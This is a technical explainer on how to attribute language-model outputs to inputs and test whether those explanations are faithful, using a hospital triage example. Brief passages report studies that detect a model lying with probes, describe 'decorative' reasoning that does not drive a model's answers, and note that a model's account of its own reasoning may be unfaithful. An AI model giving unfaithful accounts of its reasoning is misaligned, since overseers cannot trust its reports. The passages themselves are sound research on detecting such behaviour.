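Suppose a head gives a full stop a weight of 0.9, but raising that weight would not change the output. The gradient is then 0, so the full stop's score from this head is also 0. If "denies" has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 2, its score is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The gradient accounts for everything that later layers do with the attention, and computing it requires one backward pass and access to the model's weights.

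Because this version sets negative results to zero, it can't show which words counted against the output. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to an attention weight, and removing a word is a large change.

### A comparison on clinical records

Fan and colleagues compared six methods on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. They predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained a transformer, a recurrent model called StageNet, and StageNet with an added attention layer. They judged the methods by how much the prediction changed when they removed features with high or low scores, and used random scores as a baseline.

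Gradient-weighted attention works only on the two models with attention, so it ran on six pairings of model and task. The other methods ran on all nine.

| Method | Beat random scores | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
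| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

GIM is a gradient method that adjusts how gradients pass through the softmax and other steps. GIM, DeepLIFT and LIME all did worse than random scores in some pairings, so even a well-known method may not work on a particular model.

Gradient-weighted attention was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and they advise against both. Speed matters less to someone explaining one disputed decision, since SHAP would take about eight seconds per patient. In that case, the stronger objection to SHAP is that integrated gradients beat it in seven of the nine pairings.

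These results don't show that an ordinary attention map is faithful, because raw attention was not among the methods compared. The records consisted of diagnosis codes and laboratory results, so the ranking may not hold for text. With only six pairings, a lead of four to two over integrated gradients could easily be chance.

This success is compatible with Yadav and Subbian's finding that retrained models produce inconsistent attention maps. Fan and colleagues tested whether scores matched the behaviour of the particular model that produced them, and a faithful method should give different scores to two models that rely on different measurements. A hospital that retrains its model should therefore recompute the scores.

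Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking for medical images in *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, which explains a vision transformer that detects breast cancer in lymph node tissue. They removed parts of each image in order of importance and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better. A method that trains a second network to predict Shapley values scored 0.19, and one that hides random parts of the image scored 0.23. Attention rollout scored 0.44 and integrated gradients 0.65, compared with 0.77 for random scores.

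In that study a pathologist found that rollout often highlighted empty background, while integrated gradients picked out individual tumour cells. Integrated gradients therefore produced the more plausible heatmaps, even though it did worse on the removal test. Rahnfeld and colleagues caution that such tests may favour methods that also work by removing parts of the input. Their findings and those of Fan and colleagues are a good reason to test methods on one's own model and data.

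Some developers show several maps at once. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that offers attention rollout, LRP and a map of the attention between image and text, on the grounds that agreement between methods with different weaknesses is more trustworthy than a single map. That is reasonable if the methods are independent. But rollout and the image–text map both come from attention weights, so they could agree and share the same error.

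### Attribution for generated text

A classifier gives one label, but a language model may write several paragraphs before it reaches an answer. To explain a whole response, researchers usually keep its text fixed and measure how probable the model finds it:

F = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The formula adds up the log-probability of each token yₜ in the response, given the prompt x and the response so far. Removing a prompt token and recalculating F gives a leave-one-out score for the entire response. If the model picks its words partly at random, the explanation must also identify which response it covers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent response.

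**Tracing through intermediate sentences.** Suppose the hospital's model first writes "The patient has no chest pain" and then "Not urgent". The label may depend mostly on the model's own sentence, and an ordinary attribution method will assign most of the attribution to that sentence. This is correct for direct influence, but a nurse wants to know which part of the patient's note led to the label.

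In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by applying AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B on a retrieval task. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%, while the share of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the credit back through the intermediate sentences. Their method, CAGE, uses any ordinary attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each sentence's incoming scores sum to 1. If the grid A holds these direct shares, the total influence, including every indirect route, is:

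Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

For example, suppose 0.2 of the credit for "Not urgent" goes directly to the first sentence of the patient's note and 0.8 goes to the model's own sentence. Of the credit for the model's sentence, 0.25 goes to the first sentence of the note and 0.75 to the second. The first sentence of the note then gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the second gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A method that counted only direct influence would give the second sentence a score of 0.

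Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. On arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, CAGE spread credit over the relevant sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons. In tests that removed prompt sentences in order of their scores, CAGE improved on direct attribution in all 80 comparisons reported for arithmetic, question answering and fact retrieval. The average gain was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other tasks.

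The main drawback of the method is that it discards evidence against the output. If "severe bleeding" made "not urgent" less likely, the method sets the phrase's negative score to zero, and the phrase disappears from the explanation. Walker and Ewetz say that keeping negative scores made the calculation unstable. They also describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

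**Long responses.** Running an attribution method separately for every generated token soon becomes slow as responses get longer. According to Pan and colleagues, integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours for a response of 5,000 tokens. Their method, FlashTrace, treats a stretch of tokens as a single target and traces the important reasoning tokens back to the prompt. It took under 20 seconds for 5,000 tokens, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies similar tracing to models that answer questions about images.

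FlashTrace has no negative scores either. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restores them. The method runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text token. It then works backwards through the model, dividing the measured difference in F among those tokens. The scores sum to that difference, and are positive for tokens that supported the response and negative for tokens that opposed it.

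In a test that removes tokens in order of importance, DeltaTrace scored best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. It also works on Qwen3.5-9B, despite that model's linear-attention layers, and beat FlashTrace on nine of the 13 tasks. The results may favour DeltaTrace somewhat, because the test replaces removed tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline. DeltaTrace splits the attribution for a product equally between its factors, so its scores, like LRP's, can depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation.

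A method that keeps the response fixed can't show how a change to the input would affect the label if the model also rewrote its reasoning. If someone deletes "denies" from the patient's note but keeps the model's sentence "The patient has no chest pain", the label will probably stay the same, but it might change if the model wrote its reasoning afresh. To find out, the practitioner has to delete the word and have the model generate a new response, preferably several times.

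### Learning how to combine the heads

Instead of averaging attention over heads, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, gives a source (a token or sentence in the input) this score:

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ × Attnₗₕ(s)

Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention that head *h* in layer *l* gives to source *s*, averaged over the generated tokens. The coefficient θₗₕ is the same for every text. To learn the coefficients, the researchers blocked attention to a random half of the sources 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and recorded how the probability of the response changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted those changes.

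This training takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but it happens only once per model. Afterwards, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 performed about as well as a LIME-style method that fits a new linear model to each response, which needed at least 32 runs per response.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and stated that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to that statement, while averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Averaged attention generally did poorly on this model. AT2's coefficients, trained on a general set of instructions, also worked well on news summaries and question answering, so a practitioner may not need training examples from the exact task.

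AT2 shows that attention weights can contain enough information to predict what a model would do without part of its input. This doesn't make a raw map trustworthy, because researchers needed thousands of removal experiments to learn which heads to count before they could use that information. The coefficients are specific to one model, so a new version would need new ones. A fixed coefficient also can't represent a head that makes the output more likely in one text and less likely in another.

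### Choosing a method by access

The methods a practitioner can use depend on what they can obtain from the model. The table gives the approximate computation needed to explain one output for a text of *n* tokens.

| Method | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs for altered texts | n + 1 runs |
| Kernel SHAP, LIME | Outputs for altered texts | Often hundreds of runs |
| Integrated gradients | Weights and gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations |
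| LRP | Weights, with a rule for each kind of layer | One run and one backward pass |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | One run |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Attention weights and gradients | One run and one backward pass |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than one run, after training |

**Full weights.** Someone who can run the model on their own computers can use any of these methods. A sensible start is to compute gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients, then delete the highest-scoring words or phrases one at a time to see whether the output changes. CAGE or DeltaTrace is more suitable for a response with long reasoning. Fast implementations of attention often don't store the attention weights, so the software may have to recompute them before drawing a map or running an attention-based method.

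If a supplier provides recorded attention weights and internal vectors but not the model, the practitioner can still compute attention rollout and norm-weighted attention, or AT2 scores if the supplier has trained the coefficients. Without gradients or new runs, rollout and norm-weighted attention can't distinguish the reasons for one label from the reasons for another. The explanation should present them as a description of where information may have flowed, and the practitioner should ask the supplier to rerun the model with a few key phrases removed.

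**An interface that returns only text.** Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP still work if the interface also returns probabilities. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents another method that works in this case, which estimates how much each step in a model's written reasoning influenced later steps. But this method needs the probability of a fixed text, and some interfaces give probabilities only for text that the model has just written.

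If the interface returns no probabilities, the practitioner can run the original and the altered note many times and compare how often each returns a given label. With 100 runs of each, the measured difference can be off by up to about 14 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Testing 30 words this way would take 3,100 runs, so it is better to test a few whole phrases chosen in advance. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, one run per version is enough, but this test detects only changes large enough to flip the label.

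Asking the model which words mattered is no substitute for these runs, because its reply may be plausible without being faithful.

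## Testing whether a set of scores is faithful to the model

Attribution methods can disagree about the same output, so a practitioner needs a way to check each set of scores against the model's behaviour. The usual test is to keep only the highest-scoring tokens, or remove them, and measure how much the output changes. This requires only a ranking of tokens, so it works for attention maps as well as attribution scores.

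### Keeping or removing the top tokens

The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives its original answer for the text x, and r is the set of top-scored tokens, then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

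A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the top-scoring tokens were removed. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when low, since that means the model kept nearly all its confidence with only those tokens. Suppose a model gives "not urgent" a probability of 0.80 for a hospital note, and the top-scoring tokens are "denies chest pain". If the probability falls to 0.35 without those tokens and is 0.74 with only them, comprehensiveness is 0.45 (0.80 − 0.35) and sufficiency is 0.06 (0.80 − 0.74).

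The same explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. In the earlier note, where either of two sentences was enough for "not urgent", highlighting just one would give a sufficiency score near 0, which is excellent, and a comprehensiveness score near 0, which is poor. This is because the explanation includes one sufficient reason but leaves out the other.

The tester must also decide how many tokens to keep or remove. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of tokens people had marked in each dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts how often the predicted label changes. This measure is easier to explain to a nurse but misses changes too small to flip the label. When comparing two methods, the tester should remove the same amount of text for each. *Faithfulness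 Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that these tests can otherwise penalise a method unfairly for losing more information.

A comprehensiveness score of 0.45 means little unless it is compared with the score for the same number of randomly chosen tokens. DeYoung and colleagues averaged this random baseline over ten runs. The table shows their results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, a natural language inference task.

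| Source of scores | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

All three methods clearly beat the random baseline on film reviews. On e-SNLI, attention was only slightly more comprehensive than random tokens, and its sufficiency was worse. These attention weights came from a single layer on top of BERT and a recurrent network, so the results are weak evidence about the heads inside a modern language model.

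### Why removing text distorts the test

As with leave-one-out, the output may change only because the remaining text is strange. Comparing with random removal helps, since that also leaves strange text, but it doesn't fully control for the problem because some fragments are stranger than others.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words, then tests an explanation by replacing the word with a mask token that never appeared in the training data. The model has learned nothing about this token, so its output depends largely on chance factors such as its random initial weights. Most people would not expect an explanation to depend on those.

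To see how much the removal method matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten versions each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared five removal methods. The two methods that reduced accuracy the least were blocking attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with a mask token. Deleting the tokens reduced accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than the better of these two, and replacing their vectors with zeros reduced it by up to 10.5 points more. Every method removed the same tokens, so the extra losses came from the removal method.

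They then trained models on text with missing tokens, by adding a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed. This made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to removal and lowered their accuracy on ordinary text by only 0.7 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 points to 36 after this training, which suggests that a good part of the original score reflected the model's reaction to unnatural text.

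The experiment also shows how easy it is to produce a good score. A search that tried random sets of tokens and kept the best one achieved better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, using the same amount of computation. Anyone who chooses an explanation for its score on a removal test therefore needs to check it with a different test.

### One explanation, two removal methods

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, combine the random baseline with more than one removal method. They measure how much of the model's original prediction remains when it sees only the top tokens:

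share retained = (score for the kept tokens − score for an empty input) / (original score − score for an empty input)

Subtracting the score for an empty input accounts for any bias the model shows without any text. In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and gives an empty input 0.50. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive".

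With deletion, the model's input is only those two words, and its score is 0.72. The share retained is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%. The other removal method replaces the missing words with words from other examples, excluding words that strongly suggest a label. The text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and scores 0.61, so the share retained is only 39%.

Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the percentage of these sets that it beats, which here is 92% under deletion but only 68% under replacement. They call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%.

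Their test also gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the highlighted tokens were no better than random ones:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1)

Under deletion, four of the 50 random sets do at least as well, so p is 5/51, or about 0.10. Under replacement, 16 do, so p is 17/51, or about 0.33. So even a 92% win rate is fairly weak evidence for a single text, and 50 random sets cannot give a p-value below about 0.02. A very short text limits the test further. Five words have only ten possible pairs, so the tester can try them all instead of sampling.

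### Results for seven language models

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), natural language inference (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). They used 500 examples per task and kept the top 20% of tokens, ranked either by attention averaged over all heads and layers or by simple gradients.

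For attention, changing the removal method moved the win rate across the 55% threshold in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The table shows those five, and its last row shows a case where the two methods agreed.

| Model and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
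| DeepSeek 7B, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2 2.6B, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The largest gap was 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Deletion alone would suggest that attention was clearly faithful there, while replacement alone would suggest that it was worse than random. But neither removal method is always stricter. On long reviews, replacement gave most models a higher win rate than deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text damages it more.

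Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method did worse than random. Fourteen used gradients and four used attention. Half of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, so some may not actually be worse than random. Others were clearly bad. In several short reviews, Llama 3.1's gradient scores ranked "a" first and ignored adjectives such as "heartfelt", and they beat none of the random sets.

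Attention did better than simple gradients on most of the short texts. Under deletion, it had the higher win rate in all seven models on SST-2, and in six of seven on both e-SNLI and AG News. This is evidence for attention maps, even ones that average over every head, but it has limits. Attention's win rates on SST-2 ranged from only 45% to 68%, and the researchers left integrated gradients out of the tests on the larger models because it needed too much memory. They also measured only how well the top tokens preserved the prediction, so a map could pass the test and still miss other evidence the model used.

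Smaller choices also changed the results. With GPT-2 on SST-2, rewording the instruction moved attention's win rate from 43% to 73%. In the same model and task, attention's win rate was 13% when tokens were replaced with an unknown-word token and 60% when they were deleted. Mask tokens worked well for BERT because its training included them, but GPT-2's training did not. A tester should therefore fix the prompt, the number of tokens and the removal methods before looking at any results, and report all of them.

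For one disputed hospital note, a full test would take about 206 runs of the model. The tester would run the note with only the highlighted words kept, then with only those words removed, and do the same for 50 random sets of words. Doing all this with two removal methods takes 204 runs, and the original note and an empty one add two more. If the highlighted words are all medical terms, it is fairer to draw the random sets from other medical terms, since almost any medical term may matter more than "the" or a comma. If the two removal methods disagree, the tester should report both results and treat the explanation as uncertain.

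### Agreement with human highlights

Basu and Chakraborty found that a closer match between the model's top tokens and the words a person would highlight did not predict a more faithful explanation. They compared this overlap with the win rate for three models on e-SNLI, using both attention and gradients, and all six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04.

Each correlation used 351 to 493 examples. With about 400 examples, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. But even a correlation of 0.14 would account for only about 2% of the variation in win rates, too little to make human agreement a useful substitute for testing the model. The result covers only one task, but it fits what DeYoung and colleagues found earlier on film reviews, where attention agreed more closely than LIME with the words people had marked, but LIME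 did better on both measures of faithfulness.

### Randomising, repeating and retraining the model

Removal tests change the text and keep the model fixed. Other checks change the model, and they can reveal different problems.

**Randomising the parameters.** Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained model's parameters with random values, one layer at a time from the output down, and recomputed the explanation after each step. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the model learned. In image classifiers, simple gradients changed as expected, but a popular method called guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture throughout. It behaved much like an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using any trained model.

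Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on shuffled labels and compared their explanations with those of normally trained models. An explanation that stays the same can't show how the inputs relate to the correct labels. For example, if a heatmap of a CT scan looked the same after a model had learned randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't show how scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

The results for text are mixed. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that integrated gradients scores changed almost completely when they randomised a BERT sentiment classifier, although the method's maps for an image classifier kept much of their structure. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, got less reassuring results when they compared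 the top 25% of tokens before and after randomising the layers on top of four pretrained transformers. The overlap (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) averaged 69% for simple gradients, 50% for integrated gradients and 29% for SHAP, whereas two unrelated sets would overlap by about 14%.

Part of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers turned a token's vector of scores into one number. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the scores, so positive and negative values could cancel. Zafar and colleagues used the length of the vector, which discards the signs. Adebayo and colleagues had seen a similar effect in images, where the signs of integrated gradients quickly became unrelated to the original signs, although the overall picture still looked familiar. A tester should therefore compare the signed scores as well as the top tokens.

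Scores that pass this randomisation check depend on the model's parameters, but they could still be wrong. A failure can also be misleading. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), earlier research showed that some similarity measures stay deceptively high after randomisation because patterns from the input remain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passed the check on images designed for it.

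An untrained model is also a useful comparison for removal tests. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens in order of their scores until the prediction changed. Every method needed fewer removals than a random order, even when the top layers were untrained. An untrained model still responds to some tokens more than others, and a good method should find them, so this result isn't necessarily a fault. But it means that beating a random order doesn't show that an explanation reflects anything the model learned.

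**Repeating over training seeds.** Zafar and colleagues also trained each classifier twice from different random starting values. The two versions gave the same prediction for most inputs, but their top-scoring 25% of tokens overlapped by only 56% to 68% on average, depending on the explanation method. With simple gradients, the top tokens of two trained versions overlapped no more than those of a trained and an untrained version. Each version's scores can still be faithful to that version, as with the clinical models discussed earlier, so this check shows only whether an explanation holds beyond a single trained model.

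**Retraining on reduced inputs.** The ROAR method removes the top-scored features from the training data and trains a new model on what remains. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed features contained information that the task needs. The new model has been trained on reduced inputs, so they are not unusual for it, but the test evaluates a whole set of explanations at once and uses a different model from the one being explained. Hase and colleagues avoid the first problem by using models that can handle reduced inputs, which lets a tester check one explanation at a time.

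The second problem remains if a hospital already uses a model with ordinary training. F-Fidelity, a method from 2025, fine-tunes the model on reduced inputs before testing it. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests the fine-tuned model, while an auditor needs to know about the model in use. They are right about audits of an existing system, but a developer who hasn't yet released the model can train it to handle missing text, then test and release that same version.

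### Using only changes the model was trained to handle

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs proposed making this kind of training a condition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call a set of scores faithful only if it meets two conditions for a stated family of changes:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much each change will alter the output, within a stated tolerance.
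- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for those changes.

Agreement is a stricter test than checking the top tokens, because the size of each score has to be right. It resembles an older measure, infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual change in output. The phrase "not bad" from the previous section shows why the tester has to state the family of changes. The table compares the actual fall in the phrase's sentiment score with the falls that two sets of attribution scores predict.

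| Words removed | Actual fall | Shapley values predict | Leave-one-out predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "bad" | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If the test removes only one word at a time, leave-one-out has no error. If it gives all three changes equal weight, the average squared error is 3 for leave-one-out and 1.5 for Shapley values. Which method has the lower error therefore depends on which changes the tester includes.

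The validity condition rules out most of the common removal tests on most language models, because ordinary training doesn't include notes with random words deleted or replaced. Guide Labs designed its model, Steerling-8B, to meet the condition. The model was trained to reconstruct text in which a mask token hid randomly selected words, so it learned to treat a mask as missing information. The company has an obvious interest in a standard that its own model meets, but the condition addresses the problem Hase and colleagues demonstrated.

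Masking a word is a valid change for a model trained to fill gaps, but masking "denies" only shows what happens when the model has to guess the word from its context, and it may guess correctly. With a model that lacks this training, a practitioner can get closer to a valid test by making changes that leave the note reading normally, such as replacing "denies" with "reports". This tests whether the model responds to the difference between the two words, which is often what a nurse needs to know, but it doesn't measure the effect of having no word there.

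### Testing written reasoning

The same test works on the reasoning a model writes before its answer, with sentences in place of tokens. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. GPT-5.4 did so only 0.1% of the time on film reviews, and a single sentence was enough to recover its answer 98% of the time. The researchers call such reasoning decorative, but the test can't fully establish that because, like leave-one-out, it misses redundant evidence. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) limits this problem by corrupting one step and cutting off everything after it, so later steps can't restore the missing information. Random baselines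 matter here too. In 53 of 120 tests in *ICE*, the raw comprehensiveness score led to a different verdict from the win rate against random steps, and the raw score was more favourable in 49 of those. A correct answer is also poor evidence that the model relied on its stated reasoning. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers.

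## Using probes to find what information the model holds

Removal tests can show that a word affected the output, but neither they nor attention maps show what information the model took from it. If a head gives heavy weight to "pain", the vector at that position might hold the fact that the patient denies the symptom, or only that the note mentions pain. A probe can help tell these cases apart by testing whether a simple classifier can read the denial from that vector.

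### Building a probe

For the hospital's model, a practitioner could build a probe in four steps:

1. Choose a property that people can label reliably. Here, each note either reports a symptom or denies it.
2. Run the model on the labelled notes and save the running vectors in every layer, at the symptom word and at some later positions. In "Chest pain: denied", a left-to-right model hasn't yet read "denied" when it reaches "pain".
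3. Train a linear classifier for each layer and position, and use a separate set of notes to choose among them.
4. Test the chosen classifier on notes from a different source, such as another hospital whose doctors phrase things differently.

The usual linear classifier is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the property from the vector h:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training finds the constant b and the weights w, one for each number in h. If w·h + b equals 2, the probability is about 0.88. A probe on gpt-oss would have 2,880 weights, enough to separate 500 training notes perfectly even if they were labelled at random, so only its accuracy on new notes counts. That accuracy also needs a comparison, because if 90% of the notes report the symptom, a probe that always answers "present" is right 90% of the time.

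Test examples on a new topic can still be too similar to the training examples. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that separated a small model's lies from its honest answers. The researchers trained it on 12 facts from one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. Its AUC was 1.0 every time, meaning that it ranked every lie above every honest answer. But the lies in every subject followed the same template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Similarly, a probe trained on notes that always use "denies" may only detect that word, so the test notes should include phrases such as "no chest pain" and "pain-free".

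### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe trained to predict each word's part of speech could memorise that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb", without relying on any grammatical knowledge in the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 parts of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table shows their results for ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT.

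| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the largest could memorise random labels almost as easily, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the probe or training it on fewer sentences reduced this memorisation. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting a probe's complexity, did not reliably reduce it.

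Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

In an invented example, two probes are trained to detect denied symptoms. The first is 92% accurate and scores 85% on its control task, while the second is 89% accurate and scores 55%. The second probe is the stronger evidence because its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 34 points, compared with 7 for the first. For the control task, the practitioner would label each symptom word at random, so that "pain" might always count as absent and "fever" as present. Guessing would score about 50%, so the second probe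 memorised very little. The same symptom words have to appear in the training and test notes, or even a probe that memorises well would fail the control task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the model's vectors may make some labels easier to learn. The paper tested a probe based on prompting that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, although the researchers' other tests suggested otherwise. A practitioner can therefore also train the probe on vectors from an untrained copy of the model. If the probe does just as well there, the model's training contributed little to its accuracy.

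### Information that is present but not used

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The hospital's model might represent a patient's gender because that helps it predict pronouns, but never use it to judge urgency. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changed.

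The removal starts with a linear probe, whose weights w give a direction in which the property can be read. Subtracting the part of the vector that lies in this direction gives a new vector:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 1), which has no component along w, so the probe can no longer detect the property. Another probe might still detect it along a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained a new probe and removed its direction until no linear probe did better than choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

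The table shows some of the results for BERT. Before any removal, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time. Its accuracy was this high because the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
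| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's performance far more than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used it. Probes could also detect where phrases start and end, but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The effect of removing information also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about phrase ends lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions.

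The main objection to this method is that removing a property can damage other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found serious damage. When the original method removed 765 directions to erase a finer division into 45 parts of speech, word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 14.6%. Removing 765 random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so the fall is not evidence about parts of speech.

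Two more precise methods gave a clearer answer. Mean projection uses the average vector of each class to find one direction per class, so it removed only 45 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% when 45 random directions were removed. For LEACE, which guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property, the corresponding figures were 71.0% and 94.0%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but the original method greatly overestimated how much.

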